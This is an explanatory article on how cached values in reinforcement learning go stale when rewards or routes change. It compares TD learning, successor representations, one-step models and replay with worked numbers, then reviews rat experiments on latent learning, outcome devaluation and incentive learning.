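# Stale cached values after the environment or reward changes

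## How a stored value goes out of date

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as a rat, a person or a computer program, learns from rewards which actions to take. Working out everything that might follow from each option takes time, so many agents instead store an estimate of the long-run reward that follows each option and pick the option with the highest estimate. A stored estimate that the agent looks up when choosing, without recomputing it, is called a *cached value*.

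Caching works well while the environment and rewards stay as they were when the agent learned its values. If a reward shrinks or a path starts to lead somewhere else, a value that was about right becomes wrong, and is then called a *stale value*. An agent that acts on a stale value can look stubborn, or seem to pursue a goal nobody trained it to pursue.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes caching as a general answer to a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. An agent with a full model of its surroundings and enough computing time can answer almost any question about what will happen next, while a cache gives it only a few answers, but immediately. One sweep of value iteration, a standard method for computing values from a model, takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or about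 four million steps for 1,000 states and four actions. The method usually needs several sweeps, whereas reading a cached value takes one lookup.

### One choice, two paths

In a simple example, an agent starts in a room with two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the only way on from A is to room X, where the agent receives a reward of 10. The right door leads to room B and then to room Y, where the agent receives a reward of 6. No other step gives a reward, and the episode ends at X or Y.

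The rooms are *states*, Left and Right are *actions*, and a *transition* is a step from one state to the next. Most learners count later rewards for less than earlier ones, and a *discount factor*, here 0.9, sets how much less. A reward on the next step counts in full, a reward one step after that is multiplied by 0.9, and a reward two steps after is multiplied by 0.81. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. Room A is one step from a reward of 10, so its value is 10. Going Left at the start is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going Right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. An agent that has learned these numbers goes Left, which is the better choice.

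It can learn them by *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which corrects one guess by means of the next. After each step the agent applies this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has reached, r the reward it received on the way, and γ the discount factor. The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracket holds the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected at s and what it expects one step later. At the start, where the agent chooses between Left and Right, it keeps a value for each and applies the rule to the one it took. In a 1988 paper on these methods, Richard Sutton traced the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to correct the earlier one.

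With this rule, the effect of a reward spreads backward one state at a time. Suppose all the values begin at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first trip Left, the value of A rises to 1 when the agent reaches X, but the value of Left stays at zero because A's value was still zero when the agent passed through it. On the second trip, the value of Left rises to 0.09. After hundreds of trips, the value of A settles at 10 and the value of Left at 9.

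A *model-free* agent chooses actions without predicting their consequences. It relies on cached values like these or on a stored rule that gives an action for each state.

### The payoff at X falls

Suppose an experimenter cuts the payoff at X from 10 to 2. She keeps the agent out of the start room and repeatedly places it in A, so that it walks to X and finds the smaller reward. Then she returns it to the start, where it has to choose. This procedure, which changes something late on a path and then tests the choice at the beginning, is called *revaluation*.

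The value of A drops to 9.2 after the first visit, 8.48 after the second, and 2.04, or about 2, after the fiftieth. But none of these visits began in the start room, so the rule never updated the value of Left. That value is still 9, when it should be 1.8. Back at the start, the agent compares 9 with 5.4 and goes Left.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated several kinds of learner on tasks of this form. When a learner failed one of their tests because it lacked the right stored information, no parameter settings allowed it to pass. The researchers stress that the differences between the learners are categorical and unrelated to learning speed.

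The agent needs fresh trips from the start to update the value of Left. The value of A is already 2, so each trip moves the value of Left a tenth of the way toward 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The value runs 9, 8.28, 7.63, 7.05, 6.52, 6.05, 5.63, 5.24. It falls below 5.4 only after the seventh trip, and on the eighth the agent goes Right. The seven trips earned 2 each when 6 was available, a total loss of 28.

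The agent needs seven trips because the ranking flips only after more than half the error in Left's value is gone. That value began 7.2 too high and had to come within 3.6 of the correct value. Each trip leaves 90% of the remaining error, and 0.9 first falls below one half at the seventh power. At a learning rate of 0.5 the agent would need two trips, since one produces an exact tie, and at 0.01 it would need 69. But when payoffs vary by chance, a high learning rate makes the values swing after every lucky or unlucky trip.

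If the experimenter had never put the agent down in A, recovery would have taken even longer. The values of A and Left would both have had to fall during ordinary trips, with Left updated each time toward a value of A that was itself out of date, and the agent would have switched only after 17 trips. Some learners shorten this with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of the states they have just passed through, which lets a prediction error at X correct the start room's value on the same trip, but they still have to make trips that begin at the start.

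A stale value that is too high at least brings about its own correction, since it sends the agent back to the place where it can learn better. One that is too low does the opposite. Suppose that X still pays 10 and the payoff at Y rises from 6 to 20, and the agent learns this only in room B. Right is now worth 18 at the start, but its cached value is 5.4, and an agent that always takes the larger number goes Left for good. Four trips to the right would be enough to change its preference. If it picks a door at random one time in ten, it goes Right on about one trip in twenty, and those four trips take about eighty. (An unlucky first experience can have a similar effect where nothing in the world has changed at all, which is the subject of the section on the hot stove effect.)

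### Storing visits, storing steps

Instead of values, the agent could have stored a *successor representation*, a table of how often it can expect to arrive in each later state, with later arrivals discounted. Peter Dayan (1993) showed in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* that the same TD method can learn this table. The agent stores the reward in each state separately. In the example, the row for Left has 1 for room A, 0.9 for room X, and 0 for B and Y. The row for Right has 1 for B and 0.9 for Y. To calculate an action's value, the agent multiplies each entry in that action's row by the current reward in that state and adds up the results. Left's value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, as before.

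When the agent then finds that the payoff in room X is 2, it changes one number in its list of rewards. The next time it is at the start, it calculates the value of Left as 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it goes Right without needing any more trips.

A *model-based* learner stores a *one-step model* instead of long-run totals. The model lists which state follows each action and what reward each state gives. For example, Left leads to A, A leads to X, and X gives 10. At the start, the learner follows each path through the list and adds up the discounted rewards. After the visits to A, its entry for X is 2, so it too gets 1.8 for Left and goes Right.

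So far the visit table and the one-step model do equally well. Their performance differs when the experimenter leaves the payoffs at 10 and 6 but changes the route, so that room A now leads to Y and B leads to X. The agent again learns this by being in A and in B, without passing through the start. Going Left is now worth 5.4 and going Right is worth 9.

The model-based learner changes two entries in its list, follows the paths and goes Right. The successor learner corrects its rows for A and for B, but its row for Left still has 0.9 for X and nothing for Y. It multiplies the correct rewards in its list by out-of-date counts, gets 9 for Left, and takes the wrong door. A learner with cached values does no better here than before.

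| Learner | After X falls to 2: Left, Right | Choice | After A and B swap exits: Left, Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1.8, 5.4 | Right | 5.4, 9 | Right |
| Cached values | 9, 5.4 | Left | 9, 5.4 | Left |
| Successor representation | 1.8, 5.4 | Right | 9, 5.4 | Left |
| One-step model | 1.8, 5.4 | Right | 5.4, 9 | Right |

The pattern depends on how many stored entries a single change affects. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a local change in the environment requires only a local change in a model, while cached values have to change in many places because they depend on everything downstream. If ten rooms lay in a row before X, a new payoff at X would make one model entry and ten cached values wrong. The visit table falls between the two. It stores rewards separately, so a changed reward needs only one correction, but it combines single steps into long-run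 counts, so a new doorway makes the counts wrong for every room upstream.

Russek and colleagues saw this failure in a simulated maze. Once their successor learner had a good route to a reward, they put a barrier across it and let the learner discover the barrier only from the square next to it. The table changed for that square but not for the squares between it and the start, so the learner still planned a route through the barrier.

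After the swap, recovery can also be harder than it was when the payoff fell. The correct value of Left is now 5.4, which equals the stale value of Right. If an agent always chooses the action with the larger cached value, its value for Left falls toward 5.4 without reaching it, and its value for Right is never updated. The agent therefore never switches to Right unless it makes some random choices.

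The counts in the successor representation's table also depend on how the agent was behaving when it learned them. Suppose room A has a side door to a room Z, where the reward is 1. The agent has learned to ignore that door, so the entry for Z in its row for Left is close to zero. The reward in Z then rises to 20, and the agent is shown the new reward in Z itself. Although only a reward has changed, multiplying 20 by an entry near zero adds almost nothing, so the value of Left stays at about 9, while a model-based learner would compute 0.9 × 20 = 18. Russek and colleagues built a maze task on this principle. Their successor learners failed it even when they recomputed the whole table from a one-step model before each decision, because the recomputation was still based on the old habits of movement.

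These failures occur in the basic version of the method, which learns its table one step at a time. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes a variant that also tracks how uncertain each entry is. Its Kalman filter tracks which errors tend to occur together, so evidence about one entry can change another, and the variant adapts better when transitions change. One-step models have drawbacks too. In simulations from *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), model-based learners need more computation at the moment of decision, while model-free learners usually need more experience. The successor table allows quick decisions but takes up space, since 1,000 states need a million entries.

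The three ways of storing should produce different errors, so an experimenter can infer what a learner stores from the errors it makes. Researchers have run this test on people.

### Replay and shared weights

If a model-free agent keeps a separate value for each state and learns from each step once, as it happens, its values change only along paths it travels again. Textbooks often say this of model-free values in general, but many artificial learners meet neither condition, so their values can also change for states they have not revisited.

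Many model-free agents use *experience replay*. The agent saves its past transitions in a *replay buffer*, and between steps it applies the learning rule again to some of them. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, added replay to two existing model-free methods to speed up their learning.

In the earlier example, when A has fallen to 2 and Left is still at 9, the buffer holds an old record of the agent going Left from the start, receiving no reward and arriving in A. The record is still accurate because Left still leads to A. When the agent replays it, the rule uses A's current value and lowers Left from 9 to 8.28, exactly as it would after a real trip. After seven replays, Left is at 5.24, so the agent goes Right on its first real visit to the start and loses no reward.

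Replay also gets the agent out of the trap after the swap. It can replay the old steps to the left and right equally often, whichever door it now prefers. Left's value then falls toward 5.4 while Right's rises toward 9, and after seven replays of each step, Right correctly has the higher value.

Whether an agent that learns from replay is still model-free depends partly on how the term is defined. In *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, Vanseijen and Sutton (2015) proved that a certain model-based method and a model-free method with replay produce exactly the same sequence of values. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argue that a learner with replay can plan, in the sense that it can improve its predictions by computing more on the data it already has, with the replay buffer as its record of how the world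 works.

In simulations by Russek and colleagues, a learner that replayed transitions to update cached values passed every revaluation test when it had enough replay between decisions and failed every one when it had too little. A learner that instead used replay to update a successor table could handle a simple change of reward with few replays, but it failed when routes or habits had to change. With 10,000 samples, it solved a task like the side-door one.

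The buffer holds old payoffs as well as old doors. Each time the agent replays a step from A to X with the old reward of 10, the value of A goes back up. If 90 of the buffer's 100 records of that step have the old reward and 10 have the new one, and the agent samples them evenly, the value of A settles around 9.2 and Left around 8.28, so the agent keeps going Left. More than half the records of that step would have to be new before Right had the higher value. A one-step model that averages all the payoffs recorded at X has the same weakness, so the success in the table above assumes a model that already reflects the change.

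Shared weights are the other exception. A program that learns from images meets too many states to store a number for each, so it computes all its values with one neural network, and correcting the value of one state changes weights that it uses for every state. In the simplest case, a state's value is a weighted sum of its features. An update in one state then changes the value of another by the learning rate times the prediction error times the overlap between the two states' features (the sum of the products of matching features). On the agent's first visit to A after the payoff falls, the prediction error is 2 − 10 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.5, the value of Left drops from 9 to 8.6, even though the agent has not been near the start. With an overlap of −0.5, it rises to 9.4. The value of Right may also change, for example from 5.4 to 5.0, though nothing on that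 path is different.

A neural network's values can change for states the agent has not revisited. The change may go in either direction, because it depends on how similarly the network represents two states, not on which state leads to which. So when an agent with a neural network changes its choice after revaluation, that alone does not prove it worked out the consequences.

### What makes a value stale

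The example allows an exact definition. Write C for a cached value, V_old for the true long-run reward from the same state or action under the earlier conditions, and V_now for the true figure under the present ones, assuming in both cases the kind of behaviour that C is meant to estimate. Choose a tolerance ε for what counts as about right. Then C is stale if

|C − V_old| ≤ ε and |C − V_now| > ε.

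After the payoff at X falls, the stored value of Left, which was exactly right before, is off by 7.2, so it is stale under any sensible tolerance. The stored value of Right is just as old but not stale, because 5.4 is still correct. A value that was never correct, because the agent had too little experience or bad luck, is a different kind of error. The same test applies to visit counts in a successor table and to single facts in a one-step model.

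A stale value does not always change the agent's behaviour. If the payoff at X had fallen only to 7, the correct value of Left would be 6.3. The agent, with its cached value of 9, would still go Left, and that would still be the best choice. An observer who saw only the agent's choices would notice nothing wrong until another option was worth between 6.3 and 9.

An agent can be left with a stale value for three reasons. The first is that it may never have encountered the change. If it was elsewhere when X fell to 2, the cached value, the successor table and the one-step model all still give 9 for Left. Planning and replay can't correct this, so the agent has to observe the change itself or be told about it.

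A stored value can also be out of date because the agent has experienced the change but has not yet updated the earlier values that depend on it, like the agent that has been to A and still goes Left. The agent already has all the information it needs, and more trips, replay, or planning with a model will correct the value.

The last possibility is that the agent's learning is switched off. Developers often train a network, freeze its weights and then put it to use. Such an agent can walk from the start to X a thousand times, receive 2 each time, and still have a stored value of 9 for Left, unless it also has a memory of recent events that feeds into its choices.

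These three agents behave the same way when first tested at the start, but some can be told apart by their stored values. If an agent has met the change but has not yet updated the values of earlier steps, its values are inconsistent. Left is still at 9 even though it leads straight to A, which is at 2, and the prediction error on that step is −7.2. An agent that never met the change has consistent values, so a consistency check will not detect that they are out of date. The frozen agent's values look just as consistent, and identifying it requires letting it travel the path and checking whether they change.

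## Rats that explored a maze before there was food in it

An agent that stores only values has nothing to store until it meets a reward. From the late 1920s, psychologists tested whether animals share this limitation. They let rats wander through a maze with no food in it, put food at the end some days later, and watched how quickly the rats' routes improved. Hugh Blodgett, who ran the first of these experiments at Berkeley, found that rats can learn about an environment without showing it in their behaviour until they have a reason to use what they learned. He coined the term *latent learning* for this.

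### Two experiments at Berkeley

Blodgett (1929) ran three groups of hungry rats once a day through a six-unit maze with blind alleys and counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food in the goal box every day. Another found the box empty for six days, ate in its home cages about two hours after each run, and first found food in the maze on the seventh day. The remaining group first found food there on the third day.

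Croake (1963) reports in *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats* that the rats that waited longest for food in the maze entered almost as many blind alleys on the seventh day without it as on the first. Once they had eaten there, they almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had always found food in the maze.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) repeated the experiment with more rats and a maze of 14 T-shaped units. They also included a group that stopped getting food partway through.

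| Group | Food in the goal box | Errors over 17 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Every day | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | Never | Fell a little |
| Fed late | From day 11 | Fell sharply on day 12 |
| Food removed | Days 1 to 10 | Rose after the food disappeared |

In the curves that Macmillan's *Latent Learning* reproduces for students, the late-fed rats seem to make fewer errors in the last week than the rats that had eaten in the maze from the start.

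### What a store of values predicts

Suppose a rat stores only cached values and corrects them by one-step TD learning. For ten days every reward is zero, so every prediction error is zero and the values do not change. Once food appears on day 11, its effect on the values moves back one state per run. If each choice point counts as one state, the effect takes 14 rewarded runs to reach the first choice point.

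The late-fed rats improved sharply after one meal in the maze. By the start of day 17, they had eaten there six times. After the same six meals, a one-step learner would have values favoring the correct turn at only the last six choice points, and would still be choosing at random at the first eight. A higher learning rate would make those values larger but would not move them further back in the maze.

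Removing the food tests the same learner in the opposite direction. An empty box would lower the value of the last turn first and leave the first turn's value unchanged for 13 runs. A rat that learned this way should keep running correctly through the early part of the maze, on stale values, for longer than the experiment lasted. The rats' errors rose anyway, but this is weaker evidence, because a rat that no longer expects food may just have less reason to avoid detours.

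Eligibility traces make the sudden improvement less puzzling, because they let a rat credit all its turns as soon as it reaches the food. If the credit shrinks to 81% with each step back, the first of 14 turns still gets about 6% as much as the last. A trace can't rank branches the rat didn't take on the rewarded run, but this hardly matters in a maze with a single true path. A rat that has reached the food must have taken the correct branch at every turn, and the blind alleys it passed by stay at zero.

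But a trace learner's values don't change during the ten days without food, so its first meal should help it no more than a first meal helps a learner new to the maze. The always-fed rats had their first meal on day 1, and their errors fell gradually.

Even that comparison has a flaw, which Philip Jensen regarded as built into Blodgett's design (*The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, 1957). After the same number of meals, the two groups differ in how used they are to the maze and to handling, and perhaps in how hungry they are. Rats new to the maze may make errors because they are nervous. Haney (1931) used a better control. His rats explored a maze for 72 hours over four nights, while the control rats spent their nights in a rectangular runway without blind alleys. When both groups then ran the maze for food, the explorers began with half as many errors and continued to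 make fewer for 18 days.

### Was the empty maze really unrewarding?

Clark Hull and other psychologists who held that all learning needs a reward replied that a maze without food may still contain rewards. Experimenters lifted the rats out at the end of a run, and this may itself have been a reward. *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a review of the dispute, raises this objection to a later experiment in which the rats always left the maze from an end box.

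Getting out of a blind alley may be rewarding too. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1951) built a copy of Blodgett's maze and let rats that had not eaten for 28 hours explore it without food or water. After two days the rats tended to avoid the blind alleys. Tolman and Honzik's results fit this. Ormrod (2008) points out that both of their unfed groups improved somewhat before any food appeared.

A small hidden reward could produce a sudden drop in errors. Meehl and MacCorquodale suggested that unrewarded runs make the habit of taking the true path slightly stronger than the habit of entering a blind alley, and that finding food multiplies the difference. For example, suppose the probability that a rat chooses the better of two turns is a logistic function of the difference in their values. With a difference of 0.1, the rat chooses the better turn 52% of the time. If food multiplies that difference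 by 20, the rat chooses it 88% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about which turn is better.

This explains the Berkeley curves well, and those curves alone can't refute it. Other designs test it more strictly. Buxton (1940) removed his rats from varying places during exploration, so that the goal box would not become attractive by association with leaving the maze. He then put each hungry rat straight into the goal box, let it eat a few bites, and carried it to the entrance. The explorers found their way back better than the controls did. They had not run to the food, so they could not have learned the route from a trace of such a run, but a general dislike of blind alleys might still have helped.

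Seward (1949) used a T-shaped maze with a different box at the end of each arm. After exploring both arms, the rats ate a little food in one of the boxes and then went to the start. Almost all of them chose the arm that led to the food, while rats that had never explored the maze chose at chance. In a follow-up, Seward put each rat in both boxes, with food in one box for half the rats and in the other box for the rest. The rats that had explored the maze still succeeded. A habit formed before the food appeared can't explain this, because the rats turned toward the food whichever side it was on.

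Tolman and Gleitman (1949) ran the experiment closest to the revaluation in the two-door example. Their rats found food in both end boxes of a T-shaped maze, nine times in each, so a caching rat should have stored about the same value for the two turns. The experimenters then moved the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one box and shocked it in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back and let the rats choose. Of the 25 rats, 22 turned away from the box where they had been shocked. A one-step learner could have lowered its value for that box after the shock, but it would not have changed its value for the turn that led there.

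To choose correctly, the rats had to recognise the box and know where it was. They did no better than chance when Seward swapped two identical boxes during exploration, or when he hid the room with cheesecloth and fed them in a box he had moved behind the start.

### Failed replications

Reynolds (1945) and Meehl and MacCorquodale (1949) repeated Blodgett's experiment but did not get his result. Defenders of the result replied that both had used dry pellets, whereas Blodgett's rats were hungry and thirsty and found wet mash, and that Reynolds's rats had already been in other mazes. These suspicions are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if they had been raised before the failures.

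In 1951 Donald Thistlethwaite published a review of this work with 76 references. He distinguished experiments like Blodgett's, experiments with free exploration, and experiments in which the rats' needs changed while the food or water was already in the maze. The last kind gave the most contradictory results. Spence and Lippitt, for instance, let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty learn that one arm of a Y-shaped maze led to food and the other to water. When the experimenters made them hungry or thirsty, the rats mostly chose the correct arm, but they failed to switch when the need changed the next day. The first day's reward may have given one arm a cached value, which then competed with what the rats knew about the other.

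Croake's 1973 review lists nine positive studies of free exploration and two negative ones. That tally is a little generous, since the review also reports that the differences in one of the nine were not statistically significant. Hull revised his theory in response to the evidence, adding a term for the pull of an incentive.

Philip Jensen offered a simpler explanation than a map. He thought rats confined in a blind alley would tire of what they saw there and learn to avoid it. In his first experiment, rats explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours and later did better than controls. In the second, he blocked the blind alleys during exploration and opened them for the test, and the advantage disappeared. It was also absent in a maze that never had blind alleys. The first two results fit his theory, but a rat with a map would also have known nothing about alleys it had never seen. The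 maze without blind alleys had many routes to the food, so a map would have helped less there. The first two experiments used only 21 rats each, too few to rule out a modest advantage.

### Where the exploring ends

Exploration helps more when it ends where the food will later be. Karn and Porter (1946) let one group of rats explore until they reached the future food location, and removed another group after the same amount of time, wherever they were in the maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) calls these *targeted* and *continuous* pre-exposure, and reports that targeted rats later learned significantly better than continuous ones, which did better than rats with no exploration. Croake's thesis says the same study's results were in the expected direction but not significant, so this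 ranking is less certain.

Sutherland and Linggard (1982) found a larger difference in a pool where rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Some rats had already been trained with the platform in its correct place, some with a platform in the wrong place (*mistargeted* pre-exposure), and some had only been in a pool in another room. The rats that knew the correct place were much faster than the others. The rats that had learned the wrong place were slower at first than those new to the pool, but became faster than them soon after finding the correct place.

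Menezes and colleagues tried to reproduce these patterns with a *deep successor representation*, which uses neural networks instead of a table of expected visits. Simulated agents explored an open 10-by-10 grid or a copy of Tolman's maze for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. All the exploring groups learned faster overall than agents that hadn't explored first, and the targeted group was fastest. When the agents saw the grid as images, the mistargeted group did worst in the first few rewarded trials and then recovered, as the rats had.

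The difference comes from the visits the agent learns to expect. When every exploring trial stops at the future goal, the agent learns to predict that its paths will end there, and those predictions produce useful values as soon as the goal is rewarded. Continuous exploration instead spreads the expected visits across the maze. The researchers also tested Dyna-DQN, which trains its values on stored single steps, and found that the kind of exploration made no such difference.

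Part of the targeted group's lead may have come from how the researchers imitated the time a rat spends shut in the goal box. In every condition except the continuous one, they made the agents replay a step from the final location to itself, which raises the expected visits to that location whatever route the agent took. In the simulated copy of Tolman's maze, agents without these extra steps learned more slowly and less stably, though agents that had already explored the maze still improved sooner than newcomers.

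### A map that leads the wrong way

The mistargeted rats show that information about a place can do harm even if it contains no values. A successor table reflects old habits, as in the example of the side door to room Z. If a rat's exploration kept ending at the wrong platform, its table would hold few expected visits to the right one, so a reward there would only slightly raise the value of the routes to it.

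The rats in the pool may have had this problem or a simpler one. The platform let them get out of the water, so its old location could have acquired a cached value that became stale when the platform moved. Both explanations predict a slow start. The rats later did better than newcomers, which suggests that they had also learned something about the pool that remained useful, such as how places relate to the marks around it.

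Restricting movement during exploration also affects what an agent stores. In the simulations, with trials limited to 500 steps, exploring with one-way doors helped successor agents later learn Tolman's maze without doors. It did not help Dyna-DQN agents. Daub (1933) had tested rats with doors only in the rewarded phase, and found that the doors let rats new to the maze do about as well as rats that had explored it.

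### Values, visits or a map

The experiments make it hard to believe that rats store only the values of turns. Seward's rats and Tolman and Gleitman's used what happened in a box to choose between turns they had not taken since. But Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, found that many of the 48 introductory textbooks he reviewed went further, claiming that latent learning proved rewards unnecessary for learning or that a mental map was its only possible explanation. The experiments establish neither claim, because some of them may have included hidden rewards, and a successor table would pass most of the tests just as a one-step model would, since food or shock changes the value of a place without changing how to get there.

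Changing the path would distinguish the two better. In Tolman's 1946 "sunburst" maze, rats learned an indirect route to food, then found it blocked and new paths fanning out in front of them. They tended to take the path leading straight toward the food, which became a standard argument for cognitive maps. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that rats take such shortcuts.

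## Rats that kept pressing for food they no longer wanted

Tolman and Gleitman's rats had eaten only nine times in each end box before one of the boxes became dangerous, and they avoided that box at their first chance. Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at Cambridge, began to study when rats adjust to such changes and when they don't, using a lever instead of a maze. The procedure, *outcome devaluation*, became the standard test of whether an animal acts on a reward's current value or its value during training.

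In the experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food, such as sucrose pellets. Then, with no lever to press, it eats the same food and gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. After a few of these pairings, it mostly stops eating the food. Finally, it returns to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses while pressing no longer delivers food. A control group goes through the same steps but gets harmless injections of salt water.

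Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to the rat. After pressing, the rat has to go to a tray to get the pellet, so pressing has a cached value of 9. After the illness a pellet is worth, say, −5, so pressing should be worth −4.5. But the rat became ill without pressing anything, so a one-step learner's cached value for pressing is still 9.

If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat would soon correct its stale value for pressing. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value would be below zero after eleven rewarded presses. The rat would then behave much like one that had worked out the consequences beforehand. When the lever delivers nothing, the sick rats and the controls both learn that pressing no longer produces pellets. If the sick rats still press less than the controls, they must have combined two things they learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are bad.

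### The same rats with and without pellets

*Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) reports both versions of the test on the same 20 rats. Each rat had two levers that delivered the same sucrose pellets. A steady light with background noise meant that one lever would deliver pellets, and a flashing light with clicks meant that the other would. After six training sessions, the rats ate pellets in plain cages on three days. Ten got lithium afterwards and ten got salt water.

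In the unrewarded test, both groups strongly preferred the lever that matched the signal, and the illness made no detectable difference. The researchers then repeated the test with pellets. The gap between press rates on the matching and wrong levers was 6.95 for the healthy rats and 3.43 for the rats that had been ill. The groups differed in every part of this test except the first interval, before any pellet had arrived.

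An animal may also ignore a devaluation because it is confused about the task. Turner and Balleine used two signals partly to rule this out, since rats that pick the right lever for each signal are not confused.

In a second experiment, with 23 rats, one of the signals became unreliable. For the last three training sessions, its lever paid during only half of the signal's appearances. When the unrewarded test came, the rats that had been ill pressed that lever less than the controls did, but they kept pressing the reliable one. The same rats, in the same session, were acting on the pellets' new worth at one lever and ignoring it at the other. They clearly knew that the pellets were bad. (Researchers can put an artificial agent through the same pair of tests, which the section on CoinRun takes up.)

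### A hundred presses or five hundred

In some early experiments with lithium, including one that Adams published in 1980, rats pressed as much as ever after the food had made them ill. Adams and Dickinson were the first to report a drop in pressing, a year later, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another for free, then made some rats ill after the earned food and others ill after the free food. In the unrewarded test, the rats that had turned against the earned food pressed less. Since both groups had been ill, a general loss of appetite could not explain the difference.

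Adams (1982) then compared short and long training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses before the illness pressed less in the unrewarded test, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as the controls. Psychologists came to call an action *goal-directed* if it changes with the current value of its outcome, and a *habit* if it does not.

A cached value of 9 is as far from −4.5 after 500 presses as after 100, but Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) proposed that the animal relies on it more with practice. In their theory, the brain both plans with a model and stores values, and it follows whichever estimate is less uncertain. TD learning passes rewards back slowly, so cached values are unreliable early in training and the brain follows the plan. After long training the cached values have settled, but planning through several steps still adds errors, so the brain follows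 the cached values instead.

Nelson and Killcross (2013), in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced*, kept training short. Their rats earned 120 rewards on a schedule that delivered one about every 30 seconds. Pressing is normally still goal-directed at this stage, but rats that had received amphetamine daily for a week before training kept pressing after the food had made them ill.

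The same rats visited the food tray less often. In the unrewarded test, rats with the aversion visited it at 39% of their earlier rate, compared with 109% for the others. These figures cover the whole experiment, including rats given a dopamine blocker during training. One-step learning predicts this difference between tray visits and pressing. During the aversion sessions, the rats collected free food from the tray before becoming ill, so they had a chance to lower the value of going there. They had no such chance to lower the value of pressing, because they had not pressed for that food.

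Long training does not always produce a habit. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported this in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Turner and Balleine note that rats tend to stay goal-directed when two actions earn two different foods, so they made both levers deliver the same pellets. Whether a habit forms depends on the number of foods and the reliability of the signals as well as the amount of practice.

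### When the rat has to taste the food again

Even a rat that plans can use an out-of-date value, because it works out what a press is worth from what the food is worth, and it may have stored the food's value too.

Bernard Balleine (1992) trained well-fed rats to press for food, then made them hungry and tested them without delivering any food. The rats pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Thirst works similarly. When very thirsty, rats that had learned two actions for two different rewards favoured the action whose reward they had previously had in that state.

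Dickinson and Balleine called this process *incentive learning*. An animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. They had found in 1991 that lowering a food's value through illness can also require incentive learning. After a single pairing of food with illness, rats kept pressing until they had tasted the food again. Turner and Balleine's three days of pairings provided this experience, because the rats encountered the pellets again on the second and third days.

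A rat may therefore fail a devaluation test because it has a stale value for either the press or the food. An experimenter can tell these apart by letting the rat taste the food away from the lever. A rat that plans will then press less, while one that relies on a cached value for the press will keep pressing as much as before until it presses and gets the food.

### A lever that announced salt

Incentive learning implies that a rat which has always found very salty water disgusting must taste it while short of salt before wanting any. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) used a cue instead of an action and found that rats did not need to taste it first.

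The 12 rats received the liquids in this experiment regardless of what they did. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and another lever was followed by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and retreat from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

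After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected drugs that mimic the brain signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the lever that had been paired with nothing did not increase. Once their salt levels recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

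A single cached value for the lever could not have changed this quickly, nor could the value of the salt if the rat had stored it as one negative number. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant a salty taste, and the state of their bodies when they saw the lever must have set the value of that taste. Robinson and Berridge describe this with a formula that adds log κ to the remembered reward, where κ reflects the current state of the body and brain. When κ is 1, its logarithm is zero, so the remembered value is unchanged. If the salt was worth −2 and κ rises to 20, the lever is worth about +1.

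They accept that rats in other experiments did not work for salt in a new state of need until they had tasted it again. They suggest that the attraction of cues can change immediately, unlike that of actions. But they also cite an experiment in which rats newly short of salt pressed more on a lever that had earned it, though that lever may also have acted as a cue.

Stored values can pass this test if the animal keeps more than one. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that it learns a separate cached value for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt, each by ordinary TD learning. To choose, it multiplies each value by its current need for that reward and adds up the results:

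V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

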